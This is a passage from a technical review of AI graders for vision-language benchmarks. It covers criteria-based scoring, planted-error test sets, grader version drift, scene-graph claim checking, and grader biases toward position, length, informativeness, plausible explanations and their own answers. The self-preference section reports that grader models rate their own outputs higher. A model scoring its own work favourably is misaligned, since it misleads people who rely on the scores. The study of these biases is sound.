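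Suppose a picture shows a man running through a station, and the question is which track he needs and how many minutes he has left. The writer might give 4 points for the track and 6 for the minutes, which require reading both a clock and a timetable. A text-only grader can apply these criteria because they contain all the necessary information from the picture.

Kim and Jung tried their criteria on answers from several VLMs, read the grader's verdicts, and rewrote or dropped questions the grader had trouble with. They then had three models grade 275 answers five times each, using either the criteria or an ordinary reference answer, with and without the image. The table shows how much scores for the same answer varied, as an average standard deviation on the 10-point scale. Gemma 2 9B graded only without the image.

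| Given to the grader | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Criteria and image | – | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Reference answer | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Reference answer and image | – | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Criteria reduced the variation by about a third for Gemma and by more than 60% for the other two. The researchers ran this test at a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0, so the variation should be smaller at 0, the setting they used for the benchmark's scores.

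Giving the graders the image along with the criteria made their scores less consistent and slightly less accurate. Agreement with human scores fell from 95.8% to 92.9% for GPT-4o, or about eight answers out of 275, and from 93.0% to 91.8% for Gemini, or about three. In one case, GPT-4o misidentified a blue door as green and rejected an answer that met the criterion. When the graders had a reference answer instead of criteria, adding the image made their scores slightly more consistent. The case for leaving out the image therefore depends on having complete criteria.

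Clearer criteria would fix only a few of the remaining errors. Kim and Jung examined 28 cases in which GPT-4o or Gemini had misgraded an answer when grading without the image. The criteria were ambiguous in 4 cases, the grader overrode them in 12, and the other 12 had no apparent cause. The human scorers used the same criteria, so these figures show how faithfully the graders applied the criteria, but not whether the criteria rewarded the right things.

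The grader for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, gives a separate verdict and a one-sentence reason for each criterion. By default, it doesn't receive the images, so that it can't make its own judgment of what they show. When an answer disagrees with the reference, it treats the reference as correct.

This kind of grading can miss invented details. If an answer names the right track and the right number of minutes but adds a dog that isn't in the picture, it still earns all 10 points, because no criterion mentions a dog. The question writer can't list every possible invention in advance, so the grader needs the image or a very detailed description of it to catch them.

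### Finding planted errors

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested how well graders that can see the image catch such errors. To build their test set, FOCUS, they chose 600 questions and other prompts about images from seven benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each, and people reviewed these answers. The model then made altered versions, each with a particular kind of error. Annotators compared every altered answer with the original and kept 1,253 with a subtle but real error that should lower the score, along with 473 with harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should not.

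- Five hundred of the errors concern visible details, such as chocolate sprinkles on a cupcake that has rainbow ones, or a pedestrian signal that isn't there.
- Another 388 are errors of reasoning. The station question comes from this group, and its altered answer sends the man to Track 7 with 30 minutes to spare, when he has 5 minutes to reach Track 4.
- In 178 cases the answer misses the context, for instance by calling a kimono a sari.
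- The remaining 187 are in stories, poems and other long texts, such as a cheerful poem about a ruined Ferris wheel.

Khan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as graders, all at their highest reasoning setting. They tried the three usual grading set-ups, and every grader received the image and the question in each.

| Set-up | What else the grader saw | What counted as a miss | Share of errors missed |
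|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | One answer at a time | The altered answer got the same score as the good one | 24.6–47.6% |
| Reference-guided scoring | The altered answer, with the good one as reference | The altered answer got full marks | 15.1–21.8% |
| Pairwise comparison | Both answers, in both orders | The grader didn't choose the good answer as the only winner | 11.6–22.8% |

The ranges cover all four graders and, for single answers and pairs, four prompts. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable set-up and single-answer scoring the least. Noticing that one text has "strawberries" and the other "raspberries" is easier than checking every detail of one text against a photo.

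But the three measures of a miss aren't equivalent. A grader that gave every altered answer 4 out of 5 without checking for errors would have no misses under the reference-guided measure. The good and altered answers were also almost identical, which made both the reference and the pair easy to use. Two models' answers to the same question will usually differ in far more than one detail. When the researchers replaced the references with reworded ones, Gemini's misses rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%.

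The harmless changes are a more serious problem for pairwise comparison. The next table shows how often the graders reacted to each kind of change when given the plainest prompt. A reaction means a different score in single-answer scoring, and a win for the original in pairwise comparison.

| Grader | Single answer: errors | Single answer: harmless changes | Pairs: errors | Pairs: harmless changes |
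|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.4% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |

When comparing the original answer with a changed version, the graders chose the original about as often when the change was harmless as when it introduced an error. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it more often when the change was harmless. Across all graders, prompts and set-ups, the rate of favouring the original was at most 11.1 points higher for errors than for harmless changes, and that gap occurred in single-answer scoring. The graders missed fewer errors in pairwise comparison, but mostly because they reacted to nearly every change.

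Khan and colleagues suggest that graders tend to pick a winner even when a tie would be right. Some of the harmless changes may also have made an answer slightly worse, not enough to deserve a lower score but enough to decide a close comparison. The single-answer figures may overstate detection because any change in score counts as a reaction, even a rise. If a grader's scores vary at random between runs, some of that variation will be counted as detection.

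Pairwise comparison remains useful for choosing between two models. A builder who uses it should include some pairs of equally good answers and check how often the grader calls a tie. Pairwise comparison ranks models but doesn't show what share of their answers were right. It also takes many more gradings. Comparing ten models with one another on a single question takes 45 pairs, or 90 gradings if each pair is graded in both orders, whereas scoring them separately takes 10.

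### Named criteria, rubrics and reasoning effort

A general prompt can be more specific without including criteria for each question. It can name qualities to score separately, such as relevance, clarity and completeness, or include a rubric that describes what each score means. The rubric in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) runs from 1 to 5, where a 1 means the answer lacks relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness. Khan and colleagues tested a rubric with much the same wording. The table shows the share of errors missed in single-answer scoring.

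| Prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Named criteria | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Rubric | 36.6% | 44.8% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| Named criteria, each with a rubric | 27.9% | 26.4% | 24.6% | 37.6% |

Naming the criteria helped every grader, but the general rubric helped none. This is probably because the rubric describes an answer's overall quality, and a long answer with one wrong color is still good overall. A criterion such as "visual grounding" (whether the image supports each claim) gives the grader a specific reason to deduct a point.

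Part of the improvement comes from how the study counted misses. With named criteria, an error counted as missed only if all the relevant scores stayed the same, so more scores meant more chances for one to change. Harmless changes also affected the scores more often with named criteria. GPT-5.4 left its score unchanged for 47.8% of them with the plain prompt, but for only 28.4% with named criteria.

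Some criteria may be harder to judge than others. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compared small open-weight VLMs with larger graders. On one set of chart captions, it measured how far the small models' scores were from those of a 70-billion-parameter grader. The paper reports no significant difference between criteria, but all ten models in that comparison were further from the larger grader on factual correctness than on informativeness, and such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance. An overall score can therefore hide weak judgments of accuracy behind better ones of style and content.

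The same study found that small graders agreed with GPT-4o about equally often with and without a reference answer. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained for grading, agreed 74.9% of the time with a reference and 75.3% without one. This doesn't contradict the benefit of references in FOCUS, because Khan and colleagues measured whether graders noticed known errors, not whether they shared another model's preferences.

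Grading correctness separately from other qualities is safer. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades correctness as yes or no and rates the explanation on other criteria, including verbosity, which runs from 0 (concise) to 5 (far too long). Averaging all these numbers without reversing the verbosity scale would reward long-winded answers.

Khan and colleagues reran their strongest prompts at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that more reasoning didn't always help. In single-answer scoring, it led to fewer missed errors, but in pairwise comparison the low or medium setting generally worked better than the high one. They couldn't see the models' reasoning, so the cause is unknown. They recommend a moderate setting, which a builder can compare with a higher one on a small sample.

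Graders sometimes described an error in their explanation but didn't lower the score for it. To find out how often, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the Gemini 3.1 Pro grader's explanations for any mention of a mistake. The search found only a few of the missed errors, more in single-answer scoring than when comparing pairs of answers. Explanations are still worth keeping because they help a person see why a score is wrong.

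### When the grader changes

Companies update and withdraw their models, and a new version may grade differently. Zhang and colleagues measured this on MM-Vet, where the reference answers average 63 words. They graded the same answers from 12 VLMs with the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, using the same prompt. The August version's scores were consistently 6% higher. For a nearly correct answer, it tended to give 1.0 where the May version gave 0.9.

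The ranking of the 12 models didn't change, so comparisons within either set of scores remained fair. But if a new model is graded in August and compared with published scores from May, it could appear 6% better without being any better.

Scores may not shift equally for all models either. Raising an answer from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.1 to the total, so a model with many nearly correct answers gains more than a model whose answers are mostly either right or wrong. The ranking could change on a benchmark where the models differ in this way or have closer scores.

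An open-weight grader avoids the problem, because anyone can store the model and run the same version years later. Kim and Jung used Gemma 2 9B for their benchmark partly for this reason. An open-weight grader may be less accurate, however. Gemma graded 89.3% of their sample correctly, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o. A builder who prefers a commercial grader should save every answer, so that the grader's next version can grade both old and new models.

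Changes to the settings can shift scores too, so a builder should fix the following before the first model is graded, and publish them with the results:

- the grader's exact version, its temperature, its reasoning setting and its limit on output length
- the full prompt, including any worked examples, rubrics and criteria
- whether the grader sees the image, and at what resolution
- the number of gradings per answer, how they are combined, and the order of the answers in pairs
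- how the software reads the score, and what happens when it can't

Some graders fail to give a verdict in the required format. Two of the small models in Laskar and colleagues' study, PaliGemma-3B and ChartGemma-3B, never did. Counting an unreadable verdict as zero would lower the score of the model that wrote the answer because of the grader's mistake. The software for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* requests the verdict again a limited number of times, then records a grading failure instead of a zero. The builder should report how many such failures each model has, since leaving out many hard questions could also distort that model's score.

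### Checking claims by program

Another approach is to break an answer into separate claims and compare them with a structured description of the image. PROVE, the benchmark introduced in *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), does this for about 5,000 photographs with unusually thorough human-written captions, averaging 136 words. Software turns each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them (for example, a mug that is red and stands on a table).

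GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers about each picture and, for each question, a short program that looks up the answer in the scene graph. The researchers ran the programs and dropped a question if its program failed (18.3%) or returned a different answer (9.8%). They removed about half of the rest for other faults, such as being trivial or ambiguous, and kept 10,500. Human annotators checked the answers to 170 questions made by the same method and judged 98.2% of them correct.

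These programs check the answer key. To grade a model's answer, a language model first splits it into facts of the same form as those in the scene graph. Let *A* be the facts in the answer, *R* the facts in the reference that the question hadn't already stated, and *C* the facts in the whole caption. The answer then gets two scores:

helpfulness = average over *r* in *R* of max<sub>*a* in *A*</sub> sim(*r*, *a*)

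truthfulness = average over *a* in *A* of max( max<sub>*c* in *C*</sub> sim(*a*, *c*), *p*(*a*) )

Here sim measures how similar two facts are in meaning, and *p*(*a*) is another model's estimate of the probability that the image supports the fact. Suppose the question is how many puppies there are, the reference is "four" and the answer is "There are four labradoodle puppies". The answer is fully helpful because it contains the number. Its truthfulness also depends on the breed, which the software checks against the caption and the image. A text-only grader given just the reference couldn't check the breed, and a list of criteria probably wouldn't include it.

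The helpfulness score worked better than the truthfulness score. Prabhu and colleagues had three people rate each of four models' answers to the 170 questions. The helpfulness score had a correlation of 0.81 with the human ratings, but the truthfulness score had only 0.45. The 13 VLMs they tested also had very similar truthfulness scores, from 77.3 to 82.6. A language model that answered from the true caption scored 85.6. It should have said very little that was false, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the scoring method.

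One likely cause is the similarity measure, since "red car" and "blue car" are close in meaning even though one may be false. A caption can also leave out something a model correctly mentions, and the model that checks the image can be wrong. PROVE replaces one large judgment with several small ones that people can inspect, but it still depends on models to extract the facts, compare them and check the image, so a builder has to freeze the versions of those models too.

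For text-only tasks, *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removed the model from grading by writing rubrics as short Python programs. Anyone can read and edit these programs, and running them again gives the same result. Grading was 192 times faster on average, and the programs recovered a substantial part of the preferences in three collections of long answers. None of the collections involved images. A program of this kind could check a claim about a photograph only if someone had first described the photograph in a searchable form, as PROVE does.

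## Biases of graders that look at the image

A grader that can see the image may still judge an answer without checking it against the image. The question and answer are text, so a fluent, detailed answer can seem right from the text alone. Graders that see the image can therefore share the biases of text-only graders, such as favoring long answers.

### Position and length

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) was an early, broad comparison of human graders with models that look at the image. The researchers collected about 17,000 answers that six VLMs had given to prompts about images. VLMs, including some of the same ones, then graded the answers by scoring each from 1 to 5, choosing the better of two, and ranking several at once. Six of the researchers provided the human judgments, and GPT-4V's judgments were the closest to theirs. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.49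 with the human scores, and it picked the same winner in 77% of the pairs that weren't ties.

The weaker graders often followed the layout of the prompt. When comparing two answers, LLaVA and CogVLM kept choosing the one in the same position. When a ranking prompt contained the sequence "ABCD", LLaVA returned that sequence 88.2% of the time. Adding more worked examples to the prompt reduced this.

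To check for position bias, a builder can have each pair graded twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A grader that always picks the first answer will then choose a different winner each time. Counting such pairs as ties cancels the bias, but leaves few pairs with a winner if the bias is strong.

To test for length bias, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 expand answers without changing their meaning. On the five-point scale, the scores GPT-4V gave rose by an average of 0.6 points and those Gemini gave by 0.75. Some of the increase may have been deserved, since a rewrite can also make an answer clearer.

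In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested newer graders more strictly. They padded 200 answers with redundant sentences, showed five graders the original and padded versions in both orders, and counted how often each grader chose the original. They also tested position bias by swapping the order of two good answers. Some graders were much more consistent than others after a swap, and padding misled them more than order did. A benchmark builder can repeat the padding check with the benchmark's own answers.

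### Removing or swapping the image

The main part of *MM-JudgeBias* tests whether graders use everything they receive. It has 1,804 samples, each with a question, an image and an answer. Twenty-six VLMs scored the answers from 1 to 10, then scored the same answers again after the researchers had removed, swapped or harmlessly altered the question or the image.

Some changes take away the evidence for the answer or contradict it, so the score should fall. If *y* is the original score and *ŷ* the new one, Lee and colleagues measure the fall as

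deviation = (*y* − *ŷ*) / (*y* − 1),

or 0 if the score stayed the same or rose. A fall from 9 to 8 when the image is blacked out gives a deviation of 1/8, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives the maximum of 1. (Answers that started at 1 don't count, because they can't fall.) Other changes shouldn't affect the score, and for these the measure is

conformity = 1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*).

A change from 9 to 8 now gives 7/8. Both measures are needed, because a grader that gave every answer a 9 would have perfect conformity and a deviation of zero. The table shows averages over all graders.

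| Change | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Deviation | 0.287 |
| No question | Deviation | 0.317 |
| Black image and no question | Deviation | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | Deviation | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | Deviation | 0.516 |
| Description of the image added to the question | Conformity | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | Conformity | 0.905 |
| Different brightness, orientation or sharpness | Conformity | 0.835 |
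| Question or keyword written on the image | Conformity | 0.874 |

The graders almost always gave very low scores to an answer that belonged to a different question, a mismatch they could detect from the text alone. When the image was mismatched instead, scores fell only about half as far.

The conformity figure for changes in appearance is harder to interpret because some of those changes mirrored the image. Mirroring swaps left and right, which can make a correct answer wrong, and in those cases a lower score from the grader is correct.

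Individual graders differed greatly on the two image tests:

| Grader | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.809 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |

The Claude figures are for the versions that reason before answering. An answer that first scored 9 would fall below 2 at Gemini 3 Pro's average and to about 7.5 at GPT-5.1's.

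A low value on the black-image test shows that the grader gives nearly the same score without any visual evidence, but the grader may still use a normal image. A black image doesn't contradict the answer, so a grader might treat it as a failed upload and judge the rest of the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have done something like this, since its scores fell sharply when the image was unrelated. GPT-5.1's scores barely fell in either test, so its low value is harder to explain this way.

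In one example, a question asks for a sum based on figures in a budget document, but the researchers replaced the document with a picture of elephants. The grader wrote that the image was unrelated, then judged only whether the answer's calculation was internally consistent.

The original prompt also required a number even when there was nothing to judge, so Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with three graders that were allowed to answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for only 9% of the black images, and its deviation on the rest was 0.12, compared with 0.11 before, so the missing option had made little difference on that test. When both the image and the question were removed, GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" 87% of the time. Its original deviation of 0.34 on that test had therefore probably understated how often it detected that something was missing.

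The researchers also tried to correct this by prompting the grader to break the task into criteria and inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn before giving a score. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini's deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.37 for black images and from 0.18 to 0.40 for unrelated ones, but it fell from 0.995 to 0.852 for unrelated questions. Average conformity also fell, from 0.916 to 0.889. A shorter instruction to verify all the inputs helped GPT-5 mini less and made LLaVA-Critic-7B worse on black images.

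All 26 VLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so a builder with a newer grader should rerun the test. The unrelated-image version is more informative and needs no new material, because the builder can shuffle the benchmark's own images.

### Seeing an error without acting on it

A grader may accept a false visual claim because it misreads the image or because it doesn't apply what it can see. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. The researchers took correct answers and changed only visual facts, such as a color or a count, leaving the reasoning intact. They counted an error when the grader didn't rate the original above the altered version. They then asked the grader the question directly. If it got that wrong too, they attributed the error to misreading.

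Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 30.5% of the pairs. It misread the image in 14.0% of the pairs, and in another 16.4% it answered the direct question correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer. This split is approximate because a grader can answer the question correctly without noticing the detail that was changed. When Park and colleagues corrupted the reasoning as well as the visual facts, graders told the good answer from the bad one more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was over 10 points lower when only the visual facts were wrong.

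The researchers reduced these errors through training. For each question, they prepared a correct answer, one with false visual facts, and one with both false visual facts and bad reasoning, and they rewarded the grader for ranking them in that order. This training cut the errors of an existing grader, Flex-Judge-VL-7B, from 23.5% to 14.3%. The errors it made despite answering the direct question correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. The training used the same kind of altered answers as the test, so the benefit may be smaller for mistakes that models make on their own.

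Most builders can't train a grader, but they can run the check by changing one visual fact by hand in each of a few dozen correct answers and asking the grader directly about that fact. If the grader mostly misreads the image, the builder needs a better grader or a sharper image. If it answers the direct questions correctly, a different prompt may be enough.

### Preferring the more informative answer

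*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a grader compared two answers to a question asking for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer said that the image didn't show the name. The other gave a name and falsely claimed that it was inscribed on a bench in the photograph. The grader chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly said that the name couldn't be determined.

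The researchers call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as facts, context or explanations. They studied the bias in pairwise comparisons from the 2024 *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark and from VL-RewardBench, a set of harder pairs.

In the first test, six graders judged without the image. On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, no grader's agreement with people fell by as much as 3 points, and two graders did slightly better. GPT-4o, for example, agreed with people on 66.5% of the pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the loss was between 1.9 and 4.0 points.

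To find out what the graders were using instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. On samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, its choices matched people's with a kappa of 0.82 and 0.88. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, so a rule that always picked that answer would have scored higher without any image than GPT-4o did with the image.

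GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected by chance. Zou and colleagues measure the bias as the difference, 59.0 points. When they balanced the benchmark so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the graders' accuracy fell to about 55%. The drop follows from averaging the two agreement rates, which for GPT-4o gives (85.3 + 26.3) / 2 = 55.8%. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a smaller bias, would score about 60%.

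The right mix of answers depends on how often the models being tested add false details, so a balanced set isn't necessarily more realistic than the original. But the result means that a grader's agreement rate on one set of answers may not hold for another.

More informative answers are usually longer, so the researchers tested whether length explained the informativeness bias. They measured length bias in the same way, by comparing accuracy when people preferred the longer answer with accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. For GPT-4o the difference was 32.9 points, compared with 59.0 for informativeness. They also had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition until the two were within five words of each other in length. This reduced the informativeness bias from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama-3.2-90B. Length therefore explains part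 of the bias but not most of it. However, the padding may have made the shorter answers look worse, which would have inflated the remaining bias.

### Repairing the answers first

One remedy is to have the grader answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. This helped GPT-4o a little when the less informative answer was better, but it lowered overall accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. GPT-4o's own answers were often brief, so true details in the answers it was grading looked unsupported. The same method raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

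The researchers' own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the answers under comparison:

1. The grader checks each answer against the image, corrects what conflicts with it, and removes unsupported claims with a note on why. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", because the image doesn't show the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text.
3. It compares the two original answers with that text and picks the better one.

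The merged text covers every detail in either answer, so the grader can penalize false details without rejecting true ones. The table shows the grader's agreement with people on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* before and after the change.

| Grader | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 85.3% → 90.1% | 26.3% → 45.3% |
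| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 79.9% → 83.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 82.2% → 86.6% | 29.3% → 50.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% → 71.2% | 80.4% → 82.9% | 33.3% → 46.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 68.6% → 71.9% | 39.1% → 44.4% |

Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight graders and both benchmarks. Length bias also fell, from 32.9 to 20.3 points for GPT-4o. The first two steps take one extra call to the grader, which raised the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in a test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B.

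Much of the bias remains after the repair. GPT-4o was still wrong more often than right when people had preferred the less informative answer. The method also depends on the grader reading the image correctly. In one failure, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but the grader allowed "5.2 million" into the merged text.

The evidence has other limits. Several of the graders are old, including GPT-4o and two LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024, and the newest commercial one is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure also uses human preference as the ground truth, so human raters are unbiased by definition, although they too can favor long or polished answers.

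Mistakes in the human labels would also make a grader look more biased than it is. Suppose people should prefer the more informative answer in 75% of pairs, but 10% of all labels are wrong at random. Then 30% of all pairs would be labeled as favoring the less informative answer, 22.5% correctly and 7.5% wrongly, so a quarter of that group would be mislabeled. Under 4% of the other group would be. A perfect grader would agree with 75% of the first group's labels and 96% of the second's, and would appear to have a bias of 21 points. Zou and colleagues found many labeling errors and corrected them by hand before testing, which should have reduced the problem, and random errors of this size couldn't produce a gap of 59 points anyway. Some of the smaller gaps, such as Phi-4-multimodal's 29.5 points, are less certain to reflect real bias.

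A builder can test for this bias by grouping human-checked pairs by whether the right or the wrong answer is more informative, then reporting the grader's accuracy for each group. Ordinary samples contain few pairs in which the shorter, plainer answer is right, so those are the ones to collect.

### Explanations attached to an answer

Models often explain their answers, and the explanation can lead a grader to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 graders judge 96 wrong and 84 correct answers, with and without an explanation. The graders saw the image but no reference answer. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, and 29.7% when the same answers came with an ordinary, plausible one.

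With explanations, the graders rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, but accepted more wrong ones. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The explanations had mostly made the graders more lenient, without changing how well they told correct answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's results on correct and wrong answers separately.

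Leniency of this kind still distorts a benchmark. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, graders with the average rates above would accept 0.6 × 76.7% + 0.4 × 57.6% = 69% of its answers without explanations and 0.6 × 87.4% + 0.4 × 70.3% = 81% with them. A model that gives explanations could therefore outrank an equally accurate one that doesn't.

The graders answered only 52% of the questions correctly on average when asked directly, so the effect may be smaller on easier questions. It also varied by grader. When wrong answers came with explanations, the open-weight graders' rejection rate fell by about 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of them.

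Cai and colleagues tested several prompts as remedies. One of the two best told the grader to be conservative, and the other had it answer the question before judging. Both improved the rejection of wrong answers on average, but not for every grader. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by 1.0 for InternVL3.5-8B. For questions with short answers, a benchmark builder can avoid the problem by sending the grader only the final answer, unless the benchmark also measures the explanation.

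### Grading answers from the same model

A grader may also favor its own answers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found a slight preference of this kind in GPT-4V but no clear one in Gemini. Lee and colleagues compared three models that had both written and graded answers for their benchmark, and found that the models tended to favor their own answers.

A high average for a grader's own answers isn't enough to prove bias, because those answers may really be better. The builder needs at least one other grader for comparison:

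self-preference = (own answers' lead according to the model itself) − (the same lead according to other graders).

Suppose a model scores its own answers 4.2 and a rival's 3.9, a lead of 0.3 points. If other graders score the same answers 4.0 and 3.9, the lead is 0.1, so the model's estimated self-preference is 0.2 points. The other graders may also be biased toward one of the models, so it helps to use graders from companies that have no model in the comparison.

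*CHARTANNO* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models write code to add labels, arrows and other annotations to charts. GPT-5.4 graded the meaning and design of the finished charts and was also one of the ten models tested. To check for bias, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade 1,500 outputs from five models, including GPT-5.4's own.

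The three graders' scores rose and fell together, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.885 and 0.913, where values near 1 mean high consistency. But alpha would hardly fall if a grader gave one model's outputs a small bonus. The ranking is better evidence against such a bonus, because the five models kept their order when the researchers left out GPT-5.4's scores. In the main results, GPT-5.4 also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's charts above its own for both meaning and design, whichever type of instruction the models had received.

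These results make a large self-preference unlikely in this case, though a bonus too small to change the ranking could have gone unnoticed. The comparison with human raters can't show whether there was one, because none of the 600 outputs in the main human check came from GPT-5.4. The task also differs from question answering. The grader had a reference chart and detailed criteria, so taste could influence its scores less than it could influence a choice between two image descriptions.

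When several graders are available, a simple remedy is to leave out each model's scores for its own outputs. When there is only one, a second grader can regrade a sample. Anthropic graded GDP.pdf with a Claude model, whereas the benchmark's makers chose Gemini 3 Flash. Regrading a few hundred answers from Claude and rival models with Gemini 3 Flash would show how much the grader affects Claude's lead.

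## Human raters: recruitment, agreement and bias

Researchers found most of the biases of model graders by comparing the graders' verdicts with people's. But people are biased too, and their scores depend on who they are, what instructions they get and how their verdicts are combined.

### Choosing the raters

Crowd workers are easy to hire in large numbers and suit questions that anyone can settle by looking at the image. Trained raters are a smaller group who practice on sample answers and discuss where their ratings differ before they start grading. Subject experts are needed when other people couldn't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one.

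*Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of expert rating. Its dataset, VQAonline, has 64,696 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The answers average 173 words, far too long to grade with string-matching rules. The researchers hired ten people with at least a master's degree in a relevant field, and each rated answers in one topic, such as botany, law or music. Each expert saw the reference answers and scored six models' answers to 20 questions, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4V averaged 0.76, mPLUG-Owl 0.57 and BLIP-2 0.10.

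Every expert rated all six models on the same questions, so a strict expert would have lowered all the models' scores and hardly affected their ranking. But each topic had only one expert, so the study can't show how often a second lawyer, for example, would have disagreed with the first. A builder can measure this by giving two experts some of the same questions.

The experts separated the models far more clearly than Llama 2, an early text-only grader, did. Llama 2's average scores had a correlation of 0.975 with the experts' across the six models, but a correlation can stay high even when the gaps between scores shrink. On a larger set of about 2,000 questions, Llama 2 gave BLIP-2 0.53 and mPLUG-Owl 0.62, a gap of 0.09, while the experts had found a gap of 0.47.

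### Instructions and safeguards

Written criteria need testing before the main round of rating begins. The VQAonline experts could call an answer correct if it matched all the key points of the reference answer, or if it made sense in their judgment. Read literally, these criteria give full marks to an answer that includes all the key points but also makes a false claim.

Two people can find and fix such gaps by rating the same small batch, comparing verdicts and rewriting the criteria. Chen and colleagues used this method for another task in the same project, sorting questions by the asker's purpose. Over four rounds and 105 questions, kappa between two researchers rose from 0.45 to 0.85. Some of that gain may have come from the two researchers getting used to each other, so it helps to test the final wording on someone who took no part in the discussions.

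Seeing the reference answer helps raters who don't know the subject, but it may also lead them to accept a mistake in the key or reject a good alternative. Under the VQAonline criteria, experts could overrule the reference to accept an alternative. Mañas and colleagues hid the references from their crowd raters. A builder can also ask for a verdict first, then show the reference and let the rater change it. When a rater disagrees even after seeing the reference, the key is worth checking.

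The software should hide the models' names and shuffle the order of the answers for each rater. A rater may still favor the answer on the left, but shuffling gives every model that advantage equally often. Answers can also reveal which company made the model, so the builder should search them for company and model names.

Test items are answers whose correct verdict the builder already knows, mixed in with the rest. With ten yes/no test items and a pass mark of eight, a rater who clicks at random passes 5.5% of the time. A rater who gets 95% of items right passes 99% of the time, but one who gets 80% right passes only 68% of the time. Test items therefore need to be easy for anyone who looks at the image, or they will exclude honest raters along with careless ones. A few should be well-written wrong answers, to catch raters who judge only the writing.

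### How many raters, and how to combine them

Suppose *n* raters (an odd number) judge whether an answer is correct, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

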